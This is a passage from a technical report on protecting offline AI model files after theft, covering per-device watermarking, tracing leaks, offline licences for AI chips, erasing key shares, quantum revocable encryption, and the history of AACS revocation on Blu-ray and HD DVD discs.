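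Shipping costs more because the developer can no longer send every device the same file. If a million devices each need their own 4 GB file, the developer has to send out 4 petabytes, and a technician cannot install the same file from one USB stick at several sites. Marking copies by customer organisation is much easier. For 200 hospitals, the developer would make 200 files, totalling 800 GB, and give each file a header for that hospital's machines. The developer could then trace a leaked file to a hospital but not to a machine.

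In principle, one shared file could still give each device its own marks. Naor and colleagues mention that a publisher can trace films and music by marking each segment separately. To do this with a model, the developer would set aside, say, 5% of the weights, divide them into 16 sets, and include four versions of each set. The extra versions would add 15% to the file, or 600 MB to a 4 GB model. Opening a version would require both its own key and K. Each device would permanently hold the key to one version of each set, so its combination of versions would identify it.

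This would also make posting K less useful, because K alone would no longer open the whole model. A pirate would also have to post a set of version keys, which would identify the device they came from unless the pirate mixed keys from several devices. PPMoE could not work this way in its current form because its adapters all change the same layers. The developer would need marks that each affect only their own set of weights and work in every combination.

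### Missed leaks and false accusations

Revocation coverage depends less on how many leaks the developer traces than on how widely each has spread. Suppose thieves have the keys of ten devices and have made 1,000 clones, 910 from one device and 10 from each of the others. If the developer traces only the first device, the next release shuts out 91% of the clones, while tracing only the other nine shuts out 9%. The most copied device is also the most likely to be discovered. But if a pirate uses an untraced key to recover and post K, the real coverage falls well below either figure.

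A false accusation does more harm than a missed leak. The honest customer loses later releases, the real leaker's keys keep working, and the developer may stop looking. False accusations become likely when the developer checks one leaked file against a long list of licensees. With 10,000 licensees and a 0.1% chance of wrongly matching each one, the developer should expect to name about ten innocent licensees.

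Karim, Raichur and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-Trace*, set the limit for the whole list instead. They study a network of ten stations that detect interference with satellite navigation, each with its own marked copy of a classifier. The developer allows at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that an investigation names any innocent station, and a program checks whether the recovered marks meet that limit. A match that looks strong but fails the check counts only as a lead. In their tests, the method identified the owner of each of 160 single copies and traced 712 of 720 mixtures of two copies. It named no innocent stations, while an older type of code did.

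The classifiers were small. The guarantee also assumes that the colluders learned nothing about the innocent stations' secret marks. The thief could remove the marks by training a new network to imitate the old one's answers, though this would take far more resources for a large language model. If each investigation has up to a one-in-a-thousand chance of naming the wrong station, the chance of at least one wrong name over 100 investigations is up to about 10%.

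A correct match identifies the leaked copy but not who leaked it. The leaker may be a burglar, an employee acting alone, or someone at the company that issued the copy. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme can't tell whether a copy was leaked by its recipient or from the server that issued it. If the developer revokes the customer's access anyway, the leaker may lose a source of new releases, but a customer who did nothing wrong loses them too.

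### A clone and its honest original

When tracing narrows the suspects to one device, Naor and colleagues revoke it and note that this hurts no legitimate user. That is true if the owner handed over the keys, but if somebody secretly copied the machine, revoking its keys also shuts out the owner. Nobody can tell the original from the copy by running more tests with altered headers.

The developer cannot send the owner new keys encrypted under the old ones, because the clone could read them. If the thief copied the tree keys but not the private key inside the machine's TEE, the developer can encrypt new tree keys for that TEE and include them in the next artefact. If the thief copied both, somebody has to bring the owner new keys or a new machine.

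The developer also has to be sure who the owner is. The holder of the clone can ask for replacement keys, quote the right device number, and pass any test that relies on the old keys. Purchase records or a site visit can confirm who the owner is. For a cheap consumer device, neither may be worth the cost, and the developer might instead replace any machine that the customer sends back.

Whether to revoke at once depends on how far the clone has spread. If there are a thousand clones, revoking them is probably worth one customer's inconvenience. If there is only one, and the original runs in a hospital with no network connection, the developer might deliver new keys to the hospital first and leave the old ones out of the following release, though the clone would then get one more version of the model.

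## Expiry, counters and deletion for copies already installed

When nothing new reaches a stolen copy, only a rule installed before the theft can stop it from running. The usual rule is a licence that expires on a set date or after a set amount of use unless somebody brings in a renewal. To revoke a copy, the developer stops renewing its licence.

### Renewal codes typed on a keypad

Companies that sell solar equipment on instalments to scattered customers far from the electricity grid already use such licences. Sun-Connect's *How to use keycode systems to deliver PAYG solar* explains that the devices do not turn on until the seller has passed on a record of payment. EnAccess' *Introduction to OpenPAYGO Tokens* describes an open-source design in which the customer pays, receives a code, for instance by text message, and types it on the device's keypad. The device needs no signal, so the method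 works in places without mobile coverage.

Each code has nine digits. The last three encode the number of days it adds, and the first six come from a keyed hash that the device and the seller's server both compute with the same secret key. Both apply the hash one more time for each new code, so the codes form a sequence. EnAccess' *Setting up OpenPAYGO Tokens* gives the example of a device with the starting code 123456789, where the code 927706818 adds 29 days because 818 − 789 = 29. The device stores its place in the sequence and rejects any code it has already passed.

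Customers lose codes, so the device accepts any of the next 30 in the sequence. A customer who loses 30 in a row is locked out, despite having paid, until the seller resynchronises the counter.

These codes are too weak to protect a model on a computer. For any number of days, 30 of the million possible beginnings of a code are valid, so about one guess in 33,000 succeeds. Entering that many guesses on a keypad is slow, but a program could submit them quickly unless the device limited them. Anyone who extracts the secret key can also produce codes for every device that shares it. A computer can read a longer licence from a USB stick, so a model developer can sign each licence with a private key. The device then needs only the matching public key, which doesn't help anyone forge licences.

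EnAccess codes can also take days away. In the same example, a code that sets the balance to 7 days removes 23 of the customer's 30 days. But the code works only if someone types it in, which a thief wouldn't do.

### Offline licensing for AI chips

The most developed proposal of this kind for AI hardware is offline licensing, which would stop stolen or smuggled chips from working. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip.

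A regulator issues each licence as a small signed file containing a chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they are the closest stand-in for time in use. The firmware then works as follows:

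1. When the chip starts, it looks in its permanent memory for a licence with its own chip number, a valid signature, a sensible allowance and a higher licence number than any it has used.
2. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

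The owner of air-gapped chips can collect their numbers, email them to the regulator and carry the licences it issues back to the chips. The regulator revokes a chip by issuing no more licences for it.

The firmware can enforce this only if the chip refuses to run any other firmware. The chip therefore needs verified boot, which checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware at start-up. It also needs a ratchet, which is a stored minimum version number that can only rise, and memory that the owner cannot rewrite. According to Petrie, public documentation suggested that Nvidia's H100 had these features but did not show how much protected memory was free.

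An attacker with the right equipment might still defeat a single check by altering the hardware. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building thousands of separate checks, called security blocks, into future chips. Each block performs a small, essential part of the chip's work, such as routing data, and stops when its own allowance runs out. The attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of a chip like the H100.

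Each block also generates a random number, called a nonce, and accepts only a licence signed for that nonce. Old licences therefore can't be reused, and the block doesn't need to record which ones it has used. But the owner has to carry the nonces out before bringing the licences in.

### What carries over to a model file

The licence file would work for a model almost unchanged, with the developer in the regulator's place. The main difference is that a licensed chip controls its own circuits, which nobody can copy onto another chip, but a holder who saves a model's decrypted weights can ignore the licence from then on.

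The TEE that holds the device key should therefore check the licence and release K only to a copy with a valid one. This stops a holder who has only the encrypted file. The weights also have to stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator, as in the *Tessera* design, to stop a holder who can read the machine's memory. The licence token in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* has no end date or usage limit, but a developer could add either.

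Clock cycles are a poor measure of a model's use, because the same chip does other work. A TEE could count how often the program loads the model, but the holder could load it once and leave the machine running for a year. Counting generated tokens would track use more closely, but the protected code would have to detect every token, which is easy only when the model itself runs inside the TEE.

Nonces would also let a developer revoke a clone without revoking the original, which a header can't do. Each TEE would draw its own nonces, so a renewal signed for the original would not work on the clone. The clone's holder would have to request a separate renewal, and two requests under one device number would reveal the copying. But this works only if the clone runs the developer's checks, and a thief who has extracted the device key can skip them.

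### Resetting and starving the checks

Petrie discusses most of the attacks in this table. Licences with an end date also depend on a clock, a problem the chip designs avoid by counting cycles.

| Part | What it does | How a holder can defeat it | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Ends the licence on a date | Set it back, or remove its battery | Record the latest time seen and refuse anything earlier |
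| Usage meter | Ends the licence after a certain amount of use | Interfere with the signals that it counts | Compare several meters and cancel the allowance if they disagree |
| Protected memory | Records which licences the device has used | Restore an older copy of the memory | Record them in fuses, which a chip can burn but never restore |
| Verified boot | Keeps out altered software | Install an old approved version that has a flaw | Raise the ratchet after every fix |
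| Supply of renewals | Lets the developer stop a copy by withholding them | Save up licences in advance | Demand signed proof that the device has used the earlier ones |

Recording the latest time does not fully prevent a thief from extending a licence by resetting the clock. Suppose a thief uses the device for two hours a day and, before each session, sets the clock back to when the last one ended. The device does not detect the change because the clock is never earlier than the recorded time, so the licence runs down only during use. A 30-day licence then allows 720 hours of use, which lasts almost a year.

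A clock inside the TEE with its own battery would prevent this. When the battery fails, though, the device loses the date and has to treat the licence as lapsed until someone supplies a signed time, even if the owner is honest.

Each licence burns at least one fuse, and Petrie guessed that an existing chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses, a device could accept 30-day licences for about eight years. New chips could include more, and Petrie estimates that daily licences over five years would need about 2,000. Burning a fuse takes a high voltage from outside the security block, and an attacker might cut off that supply. The block could then accept the same licence repeatedly unless it confirms that the fuse has burned.

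In the firmware design, the chip loses its remaining allowance when the power goes off. Saving the allowance would need memory that the chip can rewrite and the owner cannot, since an owner who could restore an old allowance would never run out. Petrie accepted the loss, which is tolerable in a data centre but less so on a laptop that its owner switches off every night.

All of these checks also depend on the key that signs the licences. Anyone who steals it can issue valid licences without limit, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. A developer could divide the signing power among several offices in the same way.

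### Signed packs on a Raspberry Pi

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how much such checks add to an ordinary signature. Their experiment used knowledge packs, which hold documents rather than model weights. The test pack contained 950 passages and a search index, with a signed list of file hashes. They added a sequence number, an expiry time, the name of the signing key, and the name of the embedding model, which turns text into numbers for searching.

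They then offered the device one valid new pack and nine bad ones. A program that checked only the signature and the hashes rejected three of the nine: one from an unknown signer, one with an altered passage, and one with an index from a different build. A program with additional checks rejected all nine.

| Bad pack that passed the signature and hash checks | Additional check that caught it |
|---|---|
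| An older pack | The sequence number must be higher than the installed one |
| The current pack, issued again | The same |
| An expired pack | The expiry time must be later than the device's clock |
| A pack for a different embedding model | The model must match the installed one |
| A pack signed with a revoked key | The named key must not be revoked |
| A pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | The signature must match the named key |

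The last of these attacks worked against Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's first version of the program, so they corrected it and then added the attack to the tests.

On the valid pack, the fuller program took a median of 4.55 milliseconds and the simpler one 4.53. The additional checks only compare a few values, so they would be about as quick for a model. Hashing would take longer, because the device would have to read several gigabytes instead of a small pack.

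The results apply less well to a stolen model. The experiment assumed that an attacker cannot reset the stored sequence number, but someone holding a stolen device may be able to. The program checked packs when it activated them, so a developer who wanted an installed model to stop working would have to repeat the expiry check at every load, and more often on a machine that runs continuously.

### How long a stolen copy keeps running

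If a licence lasts L days and nobody bypasses the checks, a stolen copy that gets no renewals runs for at most L days, and for L/2 days on average if the theft happens at a random point in the licence.

A stolen copy runs for longer if the thief can use the renewals meant for the original, as an exact clone can when the scheme doesn't use nonces. The clone keeps working until the developer discovers the theft, D days later, and stops renewing. It then runs until the last renewal lapses, so the total is D + L/2 days on average and D + L at most. The table uses D = 90.

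| | 30-day licence | 365-day licence |
|---|---|---|
| No renewals reach the stolen copy | 15 days on average, at most 30 | 183 days on average, at most 365 |
| It uses the original's renewals for 90 days | 105 days on average, at most 120 | 273 days on average, at most 455 |
| Each spare licence the thief also has | Adds 30 days | Adds 365 days |
| Renewals per device per year | About 12 | 1 |

A 30-day licence cuts exposure by about 168 days on average compared with a one-year licence. For 1,000 air-gapped machines, it also requires about 12,000 renewals a year instead of 1,000, each carried in by hand. If the developer takes 90 days to discover the compromise, most of the exposure under a 30-day licence comes before discovery, so an even shorter licence would help little.

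### When an honest owner misses a renewal

If a licence lasts L days and the owner renews it every R days, the owner can cope with a renewal delay of up to L − R days. Making the licence one day longer without changing the renewal schedule lets the owner cope with one more day of delay, but it can also give a thief one more day of use.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis name disaster response among the settings where connections are intermittent or absent. After a flood, for example, a field clinic might use an offline model to read chest X-rays. If the road washes out with five days left on the model's 30-day licence, and the courier cannot deliver the renewal, the model stops on the sixth day, even if patients are waiting. With a 365-day licence renewed every six months, the clinic would have had about six months to get the renewal.

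When its licence runs out, the device could slow down instead of stopping. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which discusses offline licensing as a way to pause AI development, allows for severe slowdowns as well as shutdowns when a chip exhausts its licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise considers limiting only some of a chip's functions. A clinic could manage with a model that takes ten minutes per X-ray, but a thief could not sell access to thousands of users at that speed. The delay would hardly bother a thief who wants the model for private use.

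Nonces would largely prevent the clinic from keeping a spare licence in a safe, because nobody can sign a licence for a number that the device has not yet generated. Petrie regards such stockpiling as an attack, since it lets owners keep running a model after a regulator has stopped issuing licences. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time for a satellite link or a courier if the network fails. The 2025 design is still especially unsuitable for a clinic, because every allowance returns to zero when the power goes off, which would stop the model at once.

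If someone could die because a model stops working, the developer should probably let the installed release keep running and rely on denying later releases to stolen copies.

### Destroying a key share before activation

A developer has more control over a copy that nobody has used yet. Wang (2026), in *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths*, describes a scheme for digital assets such as cryptocurrency. The scheme encrypts a root secret under a combination of the user's credential and one or more secrets held by independent custodians, all of which are needed to decrypt it. If a custodian erases one of these secrets, nobody can decrypt the root secret that way again, and the custodian doesn't have to send anyone a message.

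The same idea would work for a model awaiting installation. For each machine i, the developer draws a random 16-byte share sᵢ and ships the machine with

K ⊕ sᵢ

in place of a header entry. This reveals nothing about K to anyone without sᵢ. When the customer installs the machine, the developer supplies the share, which is short enough to read out over the telephone. If thieves steal a lorry full of machines on the way, the developer erases their shares, and those machines can never recover K by themselves.

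Withholding the shares would stop the thieves just as well, but erasing them also protects against a later break-in at the developer's offices or an employee who might sell them. This protection works only if the developer has kept no backup. The developer must also avoid losing honest customers' shares by accident. Because all machines use the same K, a thief who obtains it from any working copy of the same release can open the stolen copies too.

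Wang states that erasure gives no protection against a party who has already activated the asset, because that party has held the root secret. The remedy is to move the asset to a new root, which a model developer can do only for the next release.

### Proving deletion with quantum states

The developer can be sure that a share is erased because it does the erasing itself, but a customer cannot prove that it has deleted an installed model. *Revocable Encryption, Programs, and More* (Ananth, Mutreja and Poremba, 2024) explains that anyone holding ordinary data can keep a secret copy and pretend to have erased everything. A signed statement from a TEE is better evidence because it covers what the protected code did, but it cannot rule out that someone had already extracted the data.

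Unlike ordinary data, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly. In revocable encryption, the sender encodes a message in a quantum state and later asks for it back. If the returned state passes a test, the recipient can no longer read the message, even after learning the key. Earlier schemes allowed the recipient only one copy of the state. With many identical copies, the recipient could measure them to work out a full description of the state, then make more.

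Ananth and colleagues designed the first scheme that stays secure when an attacker holds many copies, and extended it to programs, so that someone who returns a program can no longer compute its answers. Their proofs rely on idealised models. For encryption, an attacker who has returned the copies never gets the key itself, only access to an oracle, an imaginary black box that could have decrypted the message earlier.

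A revocable program is close to what a model developer would want, but the customer would need quantum hardware to store and run it. Revoking it would also require the customer to give it back. A thief has no reason to do that, and the program keeps working until it is returned.

*After Theft* (Gianini, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a method that doesn't need the thief's cooperation. Encrypted quantum cloning produces several encrypted copies of a quantum state, but only one can ever be decrypted, because decrypting it uses up the decryption resource. If a thief steals one copy, its rightful custodian can decrypt another and so make the stolen one permanently useless. The custodian has to notice the theft and do this before the thief gets the decryption resource.

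Because it can be opened only once, this scheme is a poor fit for a model that thousands of devices must decrypt. Gianini and colleagues also describe the nearest equivalent for ordinary data: decrypting a trusted copy and then destroying the key. They concede that conventional methods will remain simpler, and often more appropriate, when the protected asset is classical, as a file of weights is.

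## Revocation in practice on Blu-ray and HD DVD discs

The best-known use of subset-difference revocation is the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which encrypts films on Blu-ray discs and did the same on HD DVD, a rival format that its makers abandoned in 2008. Disney, Warner Brothers, Sony, IBM, Microsoft and others run AACS through a licensing body, AACS LA. Players may never go online, so new discs carry the revocations. Hackers extracted keys within a year of the first discs going on sale, and press reports from the time show how long revocation took and how well it worked.

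### From the disc to the film

The specification from AACS LA (2019) cites Naor and colleagues and follows their subset-difference method closely. Its header, the media key block, contains many encrypted copies of a 16-byte media key. Playback works as follows:

1. At the factory, the player receives a 31-bit device number and a set of device keys. The number is its leaf in a tree with room for about 2.1 billion devices, and the device keys are the labels of the subset-difference scheme.
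2. When somebody inserts a disc, the player searches the block for a group that contains its leaf.
3. The player derives that group's key, which AACS calls a processing key, from its device keys. The generator for this step is built from the AES cipher.
4. The player uses the processing key to decrypt that group's copy of the media key. It can check the result against a test value in the block, which should decrypt to a string beginning 0123456789ABCDEF.
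5. The player combines the media key with a number that ordinary disc burners cannot copy. The result unlocks the title keys, which decrypt the film.

A revoked player fails at step 2, because no group in the block contains its leaf. The specification requires the player to conclude that it is revoked, but lets the manufacturer decide what the player does next. One suggestion is to display a diagnostic code for a service technician.

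AACS also makes keys from a living-room player harder to use on a computer. Many of these players get only a precursor of the media key from the block and have to combine it with further data that they obtain from the disc by a separate route. A pirate program that relies on the block alone cannot use these players' keys directly.

### The size of the block

Each group adds 21 bytes to the block, 5 to identify the group and 16 for the encrypted media key. AACS LA expects an average of 1.28 groups per revocation, so each revoked player adds about 27 bytes. Revoking 10,000 scattered players would add about 270 KB. The estimate of 300 KB for a model file is slightly higher mainly because it is based on 8 bytes for each group identifier.

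The specification sets no maximum size for the block. Every player must be able to process blocks larger than 1 MB, and 1 MB is enough for roughly 39,000 scattered revocations. A player with little memory can read the block as a stream. The file format limits the size indirectly, because each section of the block records its length in three bytes and so can't exceed 16.8 MB. A section of that size can hold about a million encrypted media keys, enough for some 800,000 revocations.

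The block also contains an ordinary signed revocation list, for computers in which a disc drive works with a separate player program. Before the drive cooperates, it checks that the program is not on the list. Each drive keeps the newest list it has seen, so a disc can deliver a revocation to a drive that has never been online. From then on, the drive should refuse the revoked program, even for older discs. This is the only part of AACS that can disable something that used to work, and it depends on the drive's software enforcing the list. A drive has to store only the first 32 KB of the list, or about 4,000 entries, although one entry can cover a range of up to 65,536 programs.

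### Keys read from memory

In the last week of December 2006, a hacker calling himself muslix64 published BackupHDDVD, a program that decrypts HD DVD films. He posted it with the keys for some films, according to Gardiner's *Next-Gen DVD DRM Hacked* (2006). The Register's *Blu-ray DRM cracked* (2007) explains that he had read a key from the memory of a player program while it was playing a disc. By 23 January, he had used much the same attack on a Blu-ray film. He had no Blu-ray player, so he worked from a file that another forum member supplied.

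AACS LA confirmed the thefts that week, although nobody had broken AES or the key tree. CDRinfo's *AACS Confirms Hacks on high-definition DVD players* (2007) reported that title keys and decrypted films were already on file-sharing sites, and that the hackers had exploited flaws in player software.

A title key opens only one film. By mid-February, a second hacker, arnezami, had extracted a processing key, which *More AACS Cracking* (Schneier, 2007) describes as opening every Blu-ray and HD DVD disc. This would be expected if AACS LA had not yet revoked any devices, because all discs could then use the same group or groups, and a group's key opens every disc whose block includes that group.

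A model developer that had not yet revoked any devices would face the same problem, because one posted group key could open every release without identifying the device that leaked it. Dividing the fleet into 1,024 groups from the start would add about 25 KB to each file. A posted key would still open the releases, but the developer could trace it to one group, about a thousandth of the fleet.

### Five months to reach the shops

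Software players needed new keys before the stolen ones were revoked. All copies of a program such as WinDVD shared one set of device keys, so revoking that set would stop every customer's copy from playing new discs. On 6 April 2007, Corel, the publisher of WinDVD, released an update with new keys. AACS LA announced that it had acted to expire the old keys and that owners could refresh their keys online. It planned for customers to update before the new discs appeared.

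Freedom to Tinker's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), a post on a Princeton University blog, explains why the player updates took months. AACS LA could issue new keys quickly, but hackers could have found them in otherwise unchanged software by repeating their analysis. The publishers therefore had to restructure the software. The studios reportedly postponed some films until the new versions were ready.

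The licence also delayed revocation. According to Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), manufacturers were entitled to 90 days' notice before AACS LA revoked their keys. Even without that rule, pressing new discs and shipping them to shops would have taken at least several weeks.

The first discs that excluded the leaked keys were due out on 22 May. Some customers received copies early and confirmed that the leaked keys did not work on them. But on 17 May, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying program, AnyDVD, to handle the new discs. SlySoft had apparently extracted keys from another player and kept them secret until AACS LA had revoked the leaked ones.

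| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the first decryption program to the WinDVD update | About 100 days |
| From the first decryption program to the first discs that excluded the leaked keys | About 146 days |
| From the first leaked player keys to those discs | About 3 months |
| From those discs going on sale to a program that could copy them | Minus 5 days |

The Los Angeles Times' *More DRM woes for Hollywood* (2007) counted SlySoft's source as the fourth player or device to have its keys extracted, after two software players and the HD DVD drive for the Xbox 360 games console. AACS LA could identify the new source by examining SlySoft's program, but another revocation would again take months to reach the shops. *AACS LA talks about cracked keys* (DVDBack23, 2007) reports that Richard Doherty of Microsoft, who was closely involved with AACS LA, defended the system and still had faith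 in it. Later versions of the media key block revoked more keys, but hackers published working keys for at least some of those versions too.

Each revocation worked as designed, and the old keys could not open new discs. But it did not stop piracy for long, because pirates needed only one key that AACS LA hadn't yet discovered. The leaked keys could also still open discs made before the revocation.

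### Shared keys and honest owners

The revocation affected every WinDVD customer, including those who had never copied a film. Jon Healey of the Los Angeles Times, whom the campaign group EFF quoted, called revoking software "a blunt instrument". Customers could keep watching new films if they installed a free update, which was easy for those with an internet connection.

Corel's warning went further than the specification requires. Neowin's *Corel updates WinDVD to stop AACS hackers* notes that a revocation should block playback only of discs made after it, but Corel told customers it would disable playback of all AACS discs if they did not install the update. It was unclear how Corel would do this.

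Standalone players can each have their own set of keys. In April 2007, AACS LA spokesman Michael Ayers told reporters that the organization could revoke one such player without affecting any other, according to CDRinfo. The key tree was designed to allow this, but the first leaks came from software whose copies shared keys, so the ability to revoke a single player was of little use.

The AACS licence treats the two kinds of player differently. A clause in Law Insider's *Shared Keys* requires products with shared keys to be able to receive periodic updates, even after AACS LA has expired their keys. Such a product isn't a stateless receiver, and its owner can recover from a revocation only because it can receive new keys. Another clause, in Law Insider's *AACS Key Expiration Sample Clauses*, prevents AACS LA from expiring keys solely because a manufacturer breached its contract, unless the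 manufacturer caused one of the listed kinds of compromise.

Shared keys would cause more trouble for offline models, because after one theft someone would have to carry an update to every air-gapped machine by hand.

### How long a release stays protected

In January 2007, before the first revocation, Freedom to Tinker's *AACS* (2007) modelled the contest between the studios and the hackers. The model assumes that hackers compromise a new player every C days on average, and that the value of protecting a film declines exponentially after its release, with time constant L. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep about

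C / (C + L)

of the value that unbreakable protection would have given them. The post offers no measurements, but guesses that C would be a matter of weeks and L of months. If C is 3 weeks and L is 13 weeks, the studios keep about 19%.

One reader of the post argued that L should be shorter, since no film in the top ten for DVD sales at the time had been there for more than five weeks. With L at 3 weeks, the studios' share would be 50%. Another reader pointed out that the formula gives zero when players are already broken, yet studios kept using the broken protection on DVDs, presumably because it still inconvenienced ordinary customers.

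A model that customers use for three years has a much larger L, 156 weeks. If C is still 3 weeks, the developer would keep about 2% under the formula. If each theft took a year, the developer would keep about 25%. The formula fits a model developer only roughly, because it assumes a steady stream of releases, but the comparison suggests that hardware matters more for models than it did for films.

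The gap between releases also matters. During the 146 days before the first corrected discs, some twenty weeks of new films went on sale with blocks that the hackers could open. A developer who ships one model a year would have only about a 40% chance of releasing anything in such a period. But a long gap also gives thieves time to find another key before the next release. If thefts happen at random, the chance that thieves find none during a gap of T days is

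exp(−T/C)

When C is 3 weeks, the chance that nobody has a fresh key on release day is 72% for a one-week gap and practically zero for a one-year gap. A thief who quietly collects keys in the meantime, as SlySoft did, can open an annual release on the day it arrives. When C is two years, the chance that nobody has a fresh key on that day is 61%.

The developer could respond much faster than AACS LA because it doesn't have to coordinate studios, disc factories and dozens of player manufacturers, and it can rewrite the header minutes before encrypting a release. Its contracts should not include anything like the 90-day notice.

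Decrypted weights are also easier to pass on than decrypted films were. In January 2007, CDRinfo considered large-scale copying of high-definition films impractical because the files were large and blank discs were expensive. A 4 GB language model is smaller than most of those films, and a thief can send it to anyone over an ordinary internet connection.
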